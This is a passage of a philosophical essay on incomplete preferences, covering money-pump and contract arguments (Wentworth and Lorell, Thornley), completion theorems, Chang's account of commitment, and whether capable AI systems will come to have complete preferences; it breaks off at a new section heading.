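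A lasting gap is harder to show. The dissertation *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* proposes that a person is indecisive between two options if and only if they strictly prefer postponing the choice to committing to either option now. This preference is a reasonable sign that someone hasn't made up their mind. But a person who hopes to discover a ranking they already have would also want more time, while someone convinced that further thought won't produce a ranking has no reason to wait. To test for a lasting gap, an observer should instead give the agent time and information, then repeat the choices in the table. If the agent still chooses both ways after small improvements to either option, the case for a lasting gap is stronger, though further reflection might still produce a ranking.

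## Would an agent with gaps choose to complete its preferences?

An agent that foresees its later choices may also be able to change them, by binding itself in advance or by rewriting its own preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to do this, because a more complete ranking would serve its current preferences better. If they are right, gaps will tend to disappear even when nothing forces the agent into a loss.

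### A committee of vetoes

Wentworth had earlier defended the opposite view. His main example of a system that nobody can exploit but that has no utility function was a financial market. How a market responds to an offer depends partly on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on past trades. The traders never decide to redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between distributions and keeps the one it has.

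Wentworth proposed treating such a system as a committee that follows the veto rule and whose members each have a complete ranking. When members disagree about two options, the committee keeps whichever it already holds. Such a committee can represent any transitive strict preferences over a finite number of options. The two-ends agent needs only two members, one with a weight of 0.4 and one with 0.6, because when both prefer one option to another, every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 ranks the two options the same way. Wentworth also suggested that human minds might work similarly, with competing wants that each block certain decisions.

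He gave up this view after an argument from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. The committee model allowed members to approve or veto each trade as it came up, but not to make contracts about future trades. Soares argued that members who can make contracts will use them to fill the gaps in the committee's preferences.

### The pizza contract

John Wentworth and David Lorell illustrate the argument with themselves as the committee. They must share a pizza, and they value the toppings as follows.

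| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David receive a few offers, each to exchange their current pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they have mushroom and the next two offers are anchovy and then sausage, they lose nothing by waiting. If nothing better follows the anchovy offer, they are stuck with mushroom.

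So they sign a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees not to veto a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto a trade from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee now ranks all five toppings, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether both of them gain depends on how often each swap comes up. In a swap from mushroom to anchovy, David gains two points and John loses one. In a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, John gains two points and David loses one. One swap of each kind leaves both a point better off, as a direct swap from mushroom to pepperoni would. But if they expect three swaps from anchovy to pepperoni for every one from mushroom to anchovy, David expects to lose three points for every two he gains, so he won't sign.

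Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem by randomising. As soon as John and David sign the contract, they draw random numbers to decide whether each gives up his veto. The probabilities are chosen so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same, which means that on average David gets no less of it and John gets no more. The contract's only effect is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

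We can check this in a small case. Suppose John and David start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. The table gives the chance that they finish with each topping.

| Final topping | Both keep their vetoes | Both give them up | John gives his up, David does so with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Anchovy | 9/64 | 7/64 | 9/64 |
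| Pepperoni | 14/64 | 19/64 | 17/64 |
| Sausage | 37/64 | 37/64 | 37/64 |
| David's expected utility | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.28 |
| John's expected utility | 3.23 | 3.34 | 3.28 |

The plain contract already helps both men here, but John gets most of the benefit because anchovy becomes rarer. If David gives up his veto with probability only 2/3, anchovy returns to its original probability of 9/64. The contract's only effect is then to move a probability of 3/64 from mushroom to pepperoni, and the two men gain equally.

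### Which preferences are stable?

The general argument applies to what Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete preferences. An agent has these if it prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option, as with pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy, or A, A− and B for the two-ends agent. Preferences are therefore strongly incomplete when a gap survives a souring and the soured option is among those the agent may face. Otherwise, they are at most weakly incomplete, and a utility function can treat any gaps as ties.

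*Why Not Subagents?* argues in three steps, given here with the two-ends agent's options.

1. Suppose the agent's preferences are strongly incomplete, and that it follows the veto rule. With probability p it adds a preference for B over A−, and with probability q it adds a preference for A over B. Raising p makes it finish with B more often, and raising q makes it finish with B less often. Set both to 1. If B is now more common than it was originally, lower p until B is as common as before. If B is less common, lower q instead. Since the frequency of B changes continuously, some value must restore it. The agent then gets A more often and A− less often.
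2. Suppose the preferences are not strongly incomplete. Put options in the same group if the agent has no preference between them. If it prefers X to Y, it must also prefer X to everything else in Y's group. Otherwise some Z in that group would either be unranked against both X and Y, which is strong incompleteness, or be preferred to X and so to Y, which would put it in a different group. The groups therefore form a single order, and numbering them from the bottom gives a utility function.
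3. An agent with strongly incomplete preferences always has an improving contract available, so it has a reason to change. Only preferences without strong incompleteness are stable, and those fit a utility function.

The third step allows an agent to stop before its preferences are complete. In the small case above, David keeps his veto with a probability of 1/3. The committee then ranks mushroom below anchovy but still has a gap between anchovy and pepperoni. Every other topping is ranked against both of those, so a utility function that gives them the same value fits all the committee's preferences.

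The conclusion is also weaker than expected utility theory, because the utility function in step 2 only ranks a finite list of options. It doesn't imply that the agent satisfies independence when it compares lotteries. When a commenter raised this point, Wentworth said he hadn't looked much into violations of independence.

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch, and they identify a complication in step 1. Moving probability from A− to A can also change what the agent can get afterwards. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas in exchange for mushroom ones, John and David should want mushroom although neither likes it much. They would then have to judge each topping by what it is likely to lead to, which changes with time and information. Mushroom loses its appeal as the last chance to trade approaches, or if there turn out to be fewer vegetarians than expected. Wentworth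 and Lorell conclude that the contract may have to specify a policy for responding to events rather than a fixed ranking.

One commenter questioned the randomisation. Suppose offers to swap mushroom for anchovy arrive at a rate of 1, and offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni at a rate of 3. To keep anchovy constant, the committee always accepts the first kind of offer and accepts the second with a probability of 1/3. If it starts with mushroom and gets exactly one offer of each kind, in that order, it reaches pepperoni only a third of the time and misses the sure gain of moving from mushroom to pepperoni the other two thirds. The commenter concluded that the contract removes strong incompleteness only with some probability, while expected utility maximisation requires removing it for certain.

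Wentworth replied that the argument was meant only to show that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences always has some improvement available, not to find the best contract. Such preferences therefore can't be part of an undominated strategy. This reply is fair, and in this example the committee that misses pepperoni also finishes with anchovy, which its original preferences don't rank below pepperoni. But John then has a pizza he likes less than the mushroom one he started with. He signed because the contract was good for him on average, but once the draw goes against him he would like to withdraw, so a randomised contract works only if it is binding.

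### Planning instead of contracting

Thornley's main objection was that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. The committee misses pepperoni because it follows the veto rule and judges each offer as if it were the last. Thornley proposed the Caprice Rule instead, which forbids a series of trades if another available series would lead to a result that every member ranks at least as high and at least one member ranks higher. If John and David have mushroom and know that they can reach pepperoni through anchovy, they may not keep mushroom. They no longer need a contract to move probability from mushroom to pepperoni, because following the rule already does this. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* rejects Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion for a similar reason, since its planning rule avoids both sure losses and missed gains.

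Wentworth answered that an agent rarely knows which trades it will be offered. For example, when someone offers John and David an anchovy pizza for their mushroom one, they can't tell whether anyone will later offer pepperoni.

Thornley replied that the agent can plan with probabilities instead. Suppose the two-ends agent has A−, which scores (9, 0), and can swap it for B. If it does, it will have a chance r of being offered A in exchange for B. If it intends to accept that second offer, swapping now gives it average scores of (10r, 10(1 − r)). At w = 0.4, swapping is worth 6 − 2r, which is always more than the 3.6 that A− is worth. At w = 0.6, swapping is worth 4 + 2r and A− is worth 5.4, so swapping is at least as good only if r is at least 0.7. The agent must therefore swap if the second offer is at least 70% likely. If it is less likely, the agent has a gap between swapping and keeping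 A−, and may do either.

An agent that keeps A− when r is 0.5 may later learn that it could have had A. Another commenter thought the agent should swap to avoid this regret, since swapping could lead to something better than A− and couldn't lead to anything worse. But as Thornley objected, this reasoning relies on Strong Competitiveness, which compares gambles state by state and leads to circular preferences.

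Wentworth is right that uncertainty is the normal case, but uncertainty doesn't justify the veto rule. In the three-offer example, John and David don't know which toppings will come up, yet they can see that giving up both vetoes would raise expected utility for both of them. An agent that plans for every possible series of offers would therefore decide at the outset not to keep both vetoes. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, the agent gets the improvement by changing its preferences, while on Thornley's it keeps its preferences and chooses a better plan. It may be hard to tell from the agent's behavior which of these it has done when it foresees many offers whose results add up.

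### Two people or one agent

If John and David are separate people, a contract can bind them in a way that planning alone can't. Once the first swap gives them anchovy, David strictly prefers to keep it, so he has reason to break a promise to allow the second swap. John would therefore be unwise to allow the first swap on the basis of that promise alone.

The two-ends agent doesn't have this problem. When it holds B and someone offers A, it doesn't prefer to keep B, so it can carry out its plan to swap without having bound itself to it. Although its gap looks like a disagreement between two members, neither "member" acts alone or can break a promise to the other. In a discussion with Wentworth, Petersen made the related point that combining several agents into a group is not the same as creating one agent with incomplete preferences.

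Wentworth thought that if members would trade with one another to produce more complete preferences, a single agent with the same gaps should commit itself to act the same way, though he said he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen asked for an example in which an agent strictly prefers such a commitment to what it would already do under Dynamic Strong Maximality. A third participant replied that the only reason such an agent can't be made better off is that it already trades its possible completions off against each other, as members under contract would. The participant gave the example of a series of steps that starts from one option, passes through others that are unranked against it, and ends with something better than the first. An agent must take these steps to get the sure gain, and in taking them it behaves like members who have made a deal.

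Someone who replies this way may be right about the agent's behaviour, but gives up the claim that the agent has a reason to change its preferences. If Dynamic Strong Maximality already secures every gain that a contract would bring, the agent gains nothing by signing one.

### Beliefs and costs

The contract also requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely. Suppose David expects three chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni for every chance to swap mushroom for anchovy, while John expects the reverse. Suppose also that the contract has John give up his veto with probability p and David give up his with probability q. David expects to gain 2p and lose 3q, so he will sign only if q is less than two thirds of p. John expects to gain 2q and lose 3p, so he will sign only if q is more than one and a half times p, and no probabilities meet both conditions.

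Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that people with different beliefs could sign other kinds of contract, such as bets or insurance. They don't work out how these would restore the argument.

Making and enforcing contracts also takes resources. In the three-offer example, the randomised contract is worth 3/64 of a point (less than 0.05) to each member, so they would be better off without it if making and enforcing it took more than that from each of them. One commenter added that contracts may fail even if they take no resources, and cited a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite on bargaining between people with private information. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good, no voluntary and self-financing procedure can in general guarantee every trade that would benefit both. David could similarly exaggerate how much he cares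 about anchovy to get better terms, and the two might fail to reach a deal. Another commenter pointed out that members may have preferences about the procedure itself. Someone who dislikes settling matters by lottery could reasonably refuse to sign.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that if a market's preferences have gaps, a third party could profit by arranging the contracts that fill them and keeping a share of the gains. They therefore ask economists who deny that markets behave like a single utility maximiser why they haven't already got rich this way. The question has some force where contracts are cheap and traders understand them. But Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people and marketing them, and this work may cost more than the contracts are worth.

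Most of these obstacles arise between people. A single agent has one set of beliefs and no reason to deceive itself about its ends.

Irreversible choices are also an obstacle for single agents. A commenter imagined John and David on a desert island, where each prefers to live but neither would give up his life for the other's. Once John is dead, no contract can lead through further trades to an outcome in which he is alive. Wentworth accepted that the argument may fail when some of the trades it relies on have no chance of happening. A weaker version still holds, in which the agent can add a preference it will never act on, but the agent is indifferent between adding it and leaving its preferences alone. Raz's choice between law and the clarinet is a similar case. A person who could move freely between careers might go from law to music and then to a better job in law, but few people get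 that series of offers, and those who don't would gain little from a contract that covered it.

### Far-sighted contracts for short-sighted traders

Wentworth and Lorell raise the most serious difficulty themselves. In the pizza example, John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future whenever they consider an offer. If they always looked ahead, they would take account of later offers when deciding what to veto. If they never looked ahead, they would see no point in a contract.

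Thornley turned this into a dilemma. If the agent foresees the available trades, it can avoid dominated results by planning. If it doesn't, it may miss a gain, but a gain it doesn't know about gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. Petersen adds in a footnote to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that complete preferences don't prevent such mistakes. An agent that is indifferent between A and B may also take A, then regret it on learning that B would have led to something better.

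Wentworth and Lorell reply that the combination makes sense when something other than the trading agent looks ahead. A designer could choose preferences for a short-sighted agent, or evolution or a training process could select them. They also suggest that members could judge every offer by its likely consequences, which would make them far-sighted at every step. That removes the inconsistency, but for a single agent it brings back the first half of Thornley's dilemma.

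Even a far-sighted designer doesn't always gain by filling the gap. Thornley gives a case with two equally likely decision trees. In the first, the agent can take A, or go on to a choice between B and A+. In the second, it can take B, or go on to a choice between A and B+. The agent is short-sighted and sees only a choice between A and B each time. If it picks A with probability p, it gets a dominated result in the first tree with probability p, and in the second with probability 1 − p. The overall probability is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. Committing the agent to A or to B therefore makes a dominated result no less likely. (In the pizza example, by contrast, the offers don't depend on what John and David chose earlier.)

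If the first tree has a probability of 0.6, the designer can reduce the risk to 0.4 by making the agent always choose B. To reduce it further, the designer has to make the agent look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead can avoid dominated results without completing its preferences. Thornley also observes that a designer can help short-sighted agents whose preferences are already complete, for instance by making them accept a mushroom pizza when vegetarians are likely to want it. He thinks the argument is more about the value of commitments than about incompleteness.

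### Would the agent mind?

An agent that plans well doesn't need to complete its preferences, and shouldn't give anything up to do so. Suppose the two-ends agent could give up a point on its first end to adopt a fixed weight of 0.55 before choosing between A and B. It would then choose A and finish with A−, although it could have kept its gap and chosen A without losing the point.

But it might not object if it had to give up nothing for the change. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because if an agent now prefers A to B, a later self with the opposite preference would choose the option the agent now ranks lower. Thornley concedes that this reason doesn't extend to gaps. If an agent has no preference between A and B now but later comes to prefer A, it will choose A, which it doesn't now rank below B. He mentions an argument by Timothy L. Williamson that agents with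 gaps will often want to keep them, because filling them would lead to choices among other options that look bad to the agent now. Thornley wasn't convinced by a short version of the argument and hadn't yet read the longer one.

With a weight of 0.55, the two-ends agent would never pick something it now ranks below another available option, at least in a single choice, because a completion keeps all of the agent's existing strict preferences. The agent would lose only its freedom to choose differently, which it doesn't now value for its own sake.

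## If an agent completes its preferences, does coherence settle how?

The weight of 0.55 was arbitrary. The two-ends agent could just as well have adopted 0.45 and taken B. If an agent like this one decides to fill its gaps, it still has to choose how, because coherence guarantees that it can fill them but leaves many ways to do so.

### The extension theorem

In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every transitive strict ranking with gaps can be extended to a transitive ranking without gaps. Kotaro Suzumura later proved that preferences in general have a completion if and only if they are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

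Bossert and Suzumura (2009) prove both halves of this theorem in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*. If the preferences contain such a circle, a completion would have to keep every preference in it, and so couldn't be transitive. If they contain none, one can build a transitive completion in three steps.

1. Add every weak preference that transitivity requires.
2. Take any two options that are still unranked, X and Y, and put X above Y. Also put every option at least as good as X above every option that Y is at least as good as.
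3. Repeat step 2 until no gaps remain.

Because the preferences are consistent, these steps never undo a strict preference or create a cycle. If there are infinitely many options, repeating the steps may never finish the job. The proof then relies on Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice and shows that a completion exists without giving a way to find it.

The theorem doesn't imply that there is only one completion, because step 2 could equally well have put Y above X. For transitive preferences, a corollary in *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) shows that some completion ranks X strictly above Y unless the agent already weakly prefers Y to X. If there is a gap between X and Y, the corollary applies in both directions, so the completions all agree only about pairs that the agent had already ranked. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the stronger result that if no two options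 in a group are ranked against each other, any ordering of the group can be extended to a completion.

In Step 1, by contrast, coherence does settle some gaps. Richard Bradley's teacher left Ann and Carol unranked but ranked Ann above Bob and Bob equal with Carol, so every completion puts Ann above Carol. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, prove that preferences are Suzumura consistent exactly when adding every ranking that transitivity requires preserves every strict preference. Coherence can therefore fill a gap that exists only because the agent hasn't drawn a conclusion from its other preferences. The two-ends agent has no such gaps, because its preferences are already transitive.

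### Counting the completions

The original table has only five options, so we can list every strict completion. Each must keep A above A− above A−−, and B above B−. The completions differ only in which two of the five places go to B and B−, so there are ten possible orders.

Some of these orders match a fixed weight. An A option with a points ties with a B option with b points when aw = b(1 − w), or w = b/(a + b). A ties with B− at 9/19 and with B at 1/2, and A− also ties with B− at 1/2. A− ties with B at 10/19, and A−− ties with B− at 9/17 and with B at 5/9. These five thresholds divide the range from 0.4 to 0.6 into six parts.

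| Weight | Order from best to worst | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 9/19 (0.474) | B, B−, A, A−, A−− | |
| 9/19 to 1/2 | B, A, B−, A−, A−− | A passes B− |
| 1/2 to 10/19 (0.526) | A, B, A−, B−, A−− | A passes B, and A− passes B− |
| 10/19 to 9/17 (0.529) | A, A−, B, B−, A−− | A− passes B |
| 9/17 to 5/9 (0.556) | A, A−, B, A−−, B− | A−− passes B− |
| 5/9 to 0.6 | A, A−, A−−, B, B− | A−− passes B |

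No weight produces the other four orders. Three of them put A and B in one order and A− and B− in the opposite order, but both pairs switch at the same weight, 1/2. The fourth is A, B, A−, A−−, B−. Ranking B above A− would require a weight below 10/19, and ranking A−− above B− would require a weight above 9/17, which is the larger number.

These four orders are complete and transitive, so they are coherent as rankings of outcomes that are certain. They fail only when the agent must also rank lotteries. At every weight, the two-ends agent is indifferent between A− and a lottery with a 90% chance of A and otherwise (0, 0), and the same holds for B− and B. If it ranks A above B, independence requires it to rank the lottery over A above the lottery over B, and so A− above B−. A slightly longer argument of the same kind rules out the fourth order.

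Expected utility theory thus rules out four of the ten completions. It can't rule out any of the other six, because an agent with any fixed weight satisfies all the axioms. If the agent also ranks every other pair of scores, each weight strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a different completion, so there are infinitely many.

All ten orders rank A or B first. An agent that adopts any of them will never take A− when it could have A. Coherence therefore rules out dominated results, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the two ends. Four of the six orders in the table rank A first because the list contains two sourings of A and only one of B. This is not evidence in A's favour, since the weights that favour A cover exactly as much of the range as the weights that favour B.

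### Is there a neutral choice?

An agent might try to choose a completion that adds as little as possible to its preferences. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, look for the complete ranking whose choices differ least from those of an agent with gaps. For every possible menu, they count the options that are maximal on one ranking but not on the other, then add up these counts. They prove that a closest complete ranking is always a completion of the agent's preferences, though there may be more than one closest ranking.

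For our five options, exactly one completion leaves out the fewest of the two-ends agent's permissible choices. The options form 31 menus, and the agent has 52 permissible choices across them. A strict ranking permits one choice from each menu, so each of the ten strict orders leaves out 21 of the 52. The ranking at w = 0.5, which ties A with B and A− with B−, permits 41 and leaves out only 11.

This ranking comes closest because it puts ties where the agent's preferences have gaps. For an agent that can't compare any of its options, as Nishimura and Ok point out, the closest complete ranking is indifference between all of them. The closest ranking may be useful to an economist who needs a complete ranking to predict choices. But its closeness gives the agent little reason to adopt it, since it depends on what else is on the list. With all five options, the closest ranking puts B− above A−−.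 If we remove A−, the closest ranking ties B− and A−−, although nothing about the agent's two ends has changed.

Splitting the difference between 0.4 and 0.6 has a similar problem, because the midpoint depends on the units. Suppose we count the first end in half-points, so that A scores (20, 0). The same preferences then correspond to weights from 1/4 to 3/7, and the midpoint of that range ranks A slightly above B, whereas the original midpoint of 0.5 ranked them equal. To defend a midpoint, the agent would first have to defend a scale for comparing its ends, which was the original difficulty.

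### Picking, and the order of offers

The agent could pick a completion arbitrarily. It may have a good reason to adopt some completion, such as needing a simple rule it can follow quickly, but this isn't a reason to adopt one completion instead of another. Richard Bradley notes that preferences can explain why an agent didn't make certain choices, but usually not why it made one permissible choice instead of another. He thinks the rest of the explanation must come from other factors, such as how someone framed the problem, which option stood out, or what the local conventions were. These factors cause the agent to adopt a particular ranking without giving it a reason for that ranking.

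A single arbitrary pick can settle the agent's whole order if the agent treats it as a lasting preference. Suppose the two-ends agent first chooses between A and B−. Both are maximal, so it may pick B−. If it now counts B− as better than A, transitivity puts B first, B− second and all the A options below them. If the agent had instead started with A−− and B and picked A−−, it would have ended up ranking every A option above every B option.

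The order in which offers arrive can therefore determine which completion the agent adopts, even if nobody intends it to. It can also influence, more mildly, an agent that avoids losses without changing its preferences, since the agent's past choices narrow the range of weights that fit its behaviour. Those choices give the agent a reason of a sort, but only to avoid a dominated result on the path it has taken. An agent that gave up A has as good a reason to refuse A− as an agent that gave up B has to refuse B−.

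Someone else may also control the order. In *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, Curello and Sinander (2020) study a committee that ranks options by voting on one pair at a time. Its chair chooses which pair comes next, and after each vote the committee accepts whatever follows by transitivity. The authors suggest that the model also fits a leader whose "crafty advisor" asks for comparisons in a well-chosen order. In the model, the leader has a fixed answer for every pair, but the answers may form a cycle.

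If an agent completes its preferences by answering questions arbitrarily, the order of the questions can easily determine the final ranking. Suppose someone can't rank law, music and teaching, but if pressed would pick law over music, music over teaching, and teaching over law. An adviser who favours teaching first asks about law and music, and the person picks law. The adviser then asks about teaching and law, and the person picks teaching. By transitivity, the final order is teaching, law, music. An adviser who favours music asks about teaching and law first, then about music and teaching, and gets music, teaching, law. The person would answer each question the same way in both cases.

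The adviser doesn't even need to know the answers in advance. Curello and Sinander show that the adviser can start by asking about their own two least favourite options, then compare the winner with their next least favourite, and so on until they find the top option. They then repeat the procedure with the remaining options. Whatever the answers, no other order of questions could have produced a ranking unambiguously closer to the adviser's own. The adviser's wishes explain the result, but they give the person being advised no reason to accept it. If anything, learning how the adviser chose the questions would be a reason to start again. If the person's answers already fitted a single ranking, every order of questions would lead to that ranking.

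### Offer rates and bargaining

The randomised contract between John and David, in which chance decides whether each gives up his veto, selects a completion less arbitrarily. Both men expect to gain from it, so they have a reason to sign. But if offers of pepperoni became more common, a contract that kept the amount of anchovy constant would need different probabilities, even if neither man's tastes had changed. A contract suited to one market may therefore produce a ranking that is a poor guide in another.

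Offer rates don't fully determine the contract either. In the three-offer example, both men gain from either the plain or the randomised contract, but John does better under the plain one and David under the randomised one. *Why Not Subagents?* leaves open which completions a system with many gaps would reach, and describes what remains as a bargaining problem.

The result of bargaining between two people might depend on who is more patient or has better alternatives. These facts explain the terms, and each person has a reason to accept them if refusing would be worse. Bargaining is harder to make sense of within a single agent, because the two-ends agent's "members" are only the weights it admits, and weights have no patience or outside alternatives. We could stipulate that the members bargain as equals, but that already assumes how much each end should count.

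### Committing to an answer

Ruth Chang's account of commitment is the most ambitious of these proposals, because on her view an agent can create a new reason. Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, distinguishes reasons that are given to us from considerations that become reasons through an act of will. She uses this distinction to explain why some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or go scuba diving. She doubts that facts about their psychology and circumstances explain these differences well, and she thinks the differences partly express who these people are.

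Her later paper, *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), compares commitment with promising. People already have a conditional reason to do what they promise, and making a promise triggers it. Chang argues that the special reasons people in a romantic relationship have to care for each other consist in their commitment, rather than being triggered by it.

If Chang is right, someone who commits to music over law has more reason the next day to practise the clarinet than to apply to law school, while someone who merely picks music does not. Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions* contrasts commitment with drifting, in which people let the world make their decisions for them. An agent that adopts whatever ranking its past offers happened to produce is drifting in this sense, even if it ends up with the same ranking that another agent reached by commitment.

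The obvious difficulty is Broome's bootstrapping objection, that merely deciding to do something can't create a reason to do it. Chang accepts a version of it. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?* (2020), she finds the problems with treating intentions as sources of reasons insurmountable, so she needs an act of will that isn't an intention. Much of the dispute between Chang and her critics is about whether such an act exists.

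Even if a commitment can give a person a reason, it does so only once they have made it. Before that, they had no more reason to commit to music than to law, since otherwise the choice wouldn't have been hard in Chang's sense. Commitment can therefore justify keeping a completion and acting on it, but not choosing that completion over the others.

A commitment may also settle less than it seems to. If the two-ends agent commits to A over B, its weight must be above 1/2, but four of the six orders in the table remain. The agent would still have to decide, for instance, whether A− is better than B. A person who has committed to music may likewise not know how large a salary would justify going back to law.

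### Could one completion be correct?

All of these proposals assume that the agent has no ranking to discover. But the best case for a correct completion is that the agent's values already imply a ranking, and gaps appear only where the agent hasn't worked it out.

Incomplete records of complete rankings are common. Gorno and Monteiro's theory covers cases where an analyst has seen only some of a person's comparisons, and Nishimura and Ok mention voting data that contain only part of each voter's ranking. An agent could also have incomplete knowledge of its own values. The teacher's values imply that Ann ranks above Carol, even if the teacher has never noticed this. Similarly, a charity may find that it protects forests only because they prevent floods that make people poor. The right exchange rate between its two projects would depend on facts about floods, but protecting forests would then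 not have been a final end.

The way people deliberate also suggests that they think there is an answer to find. *Incommensurability and Agency* describes someone looking for a house who has narrowed the search to a small place near work, a bigger one further away and one that needs repairs. Most people who conclude that the remaining houses are incommensurate continue to agonise rather than roll a die, and may go over the choice again after making it. This would be strange if they were sure that no answer existed. But they might be looking for facts they had missed, or trying to make up their minds in Chang's sense, so their behaviour doesn't show that their values already contain an answer.

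A commenter made a related argument to Thornley. Any agent represents its preferences with limited precision, so it will have tiny gaps, and a version of it with more precise preferences would do better by its own standards. This is plausible for gaps that come from rounding. It doesn't explain why the two-ends agent still has a gap when A loses three of its ten points or gains four, because that agent knows the scores exactly and only lacks a weight between its two ends.

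Ignorance of the correct weight wouldn't normally produce such a gap either. Suppose the agent believed there was a correct weight, with every value from 0.4 to 0.6 equally likely. If it valued each option by its average over these weights, A and B would both be worth 5, and it would prefer B as soon as A lost a point. Its preferences would then be complete even though it didn't know the correct weight. To explain a gap that survives souring, a defender of the ignorance view has to add that the agent can't assign such probabilities or shouldn't average in this way.

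Thornley replied to the commenter that some agents have gaps in their preferences only because they haven't bothered to work out the correct completion, but that there could also be agents for which no completion is correct. The question is whether money-pump arguments put pressure on agents of the second kind to settle on a completion anyway. The two-ends agent can be of this kind, because its definition doesn't determine a weight.

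The ignorance view also limits the role of coherence, because coherence doesn't determine which weight is correct. If the correct weight is 0.42, then B is worth 5.8 and A only 4.2, and an agent that settles on 0.55 to become coherent will make a serious mistake by its own standards, even though it will be just as safe from money pumps as an agent with the correct weight. The weight of 0.42 would be correct because of the agent's values, and the agent could find this out only by examining them.

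### Structure and content

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality can restrict an agent's final ends or only how it pursues them. An argument that forced every rational agent to complete its preferences would restrict the structure of those preferences rather than which ends the agent has. The agent would need an exchange rate between its ends, but it could choose any rate that its existing preferences allow. A charity could settle on a weight of 0.45 and favour forests, or on 0.55 and favour the relief of poverty. It would keep both ends in either case, since at both weights it still prefers more of each.

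The argument works for any pair of ends. If the first score measured the size of a stamp collection and the second how much the agent annoyed its neighbours, the tables would contain the same numbers and the same six orders. Criticising that agent's ends, or telling the charity which project matters more, requires a premise about what is worth wanting. For example, showing that relieving poverty matters more than protecting forests would restrict the charity's weight to values above 1/2. Such a premise belongs to what Chang (2022) calls substantive rationality, which concerns acting, feeling and thinking in the light of one's reasons.

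There may be an exception for ends that forbid comparison, as Raz thought friendship does. Someone with a complete ranking could still refuse to give up a friend for any sum of money. But the continuity axiom would require them to accept some tiny risk of losing the friend in return for money, and Raz might regard willingness to do that as just as bad as giving up the friend for money. If he is right about friendship, an agent that satisfies all the axioms can't have friendship as an end. That conclusion still depends on a premise about what friendship is that doesn't follow from coherence.

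## Should capable AI systems be expected to have complete preferences?

Predicting whether capable AI systems will have complete preferences requires evidence about how people train and use them, as well as a theory of rationality. Developers might reward a system for ranking every option, which could remove a gap in its preferences even if the gap was rational. An irrational gap could also persist if the system never encounters a situation where the gap leads to a worse outcome.

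### From avoiding exploitation to maximising utility

The best-known prediction relies on money pumps. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) sets out the argument as it applies to systems that roughly match or exceed human cognitive abilities.

1. An agent that violates any axiom of expected utility theory will accept some series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
2. Advanced AI won't accept such trades, because developers will work hard to make it competent, and exploitable agents are less competent.
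3. So advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximises expected utility.

Bales rejects both premises. The first fails for continuity, because an agent can violate this axiom without taking a sure loss. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and still pay a penny when the risk is one in a billion. That may be strange, but the agent gets something it wants for the penny. For completeness, Bales suspects that an exploitability argument succeeds if the aim is only to model behaviour, but he doesn't defend this view. Dynamic Strong Maximality is a reason to doubt that the argument succeeds, since an agent can follow that rule and avoid losses while keeping gaps in its preferences, even if trammelling makes some of the gaps hard to see.

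Bales objects to the second premise by pointing out that companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Being exploitable in this sense may do them little harm, since it matters only if someone actually exploits it. People who want to take advantage of an agent usually rely on fraud, force or better information, and the axioms offer no protection against these. Satisfying the axioms also takes effort that developers could spend on making the system better at something else, and maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the system represents the world in enough detail.

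Bales mentions a further problem, which applies much less to gaps than to cycles. If a system with circular preferences builds a successor with transitive ones, the successor must lack one of the system's strict preferences and may spend resources on something the system doesn't want. A completion keeps every strict preference, so a system with gaps has less reason to object to a successor with complete preferences.

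Bales thinks a weaker prediction still holds, namely that development will push AI towards behaving more like an expected utility maximiser, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. This prediction is compatible with incomplete preferences in other situations.

He also questions how informative the original prediction would be. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent looks exploitable, but it maximises utility if it values a banana most at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so a useful prediction has to specify which utility functions are likely.

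One writer on an AI safety forum describes a hypothetical trading system that gets utility from copying a profit-maximiser whenever the profit-maximiser's choice is legal, and from making no trade otherwise. This system would have a utility function and still obey the law. So even if capable systems do have complete preferences, they won't necessarily pursue a goal by any available means.

### Gaps that the training data leave out

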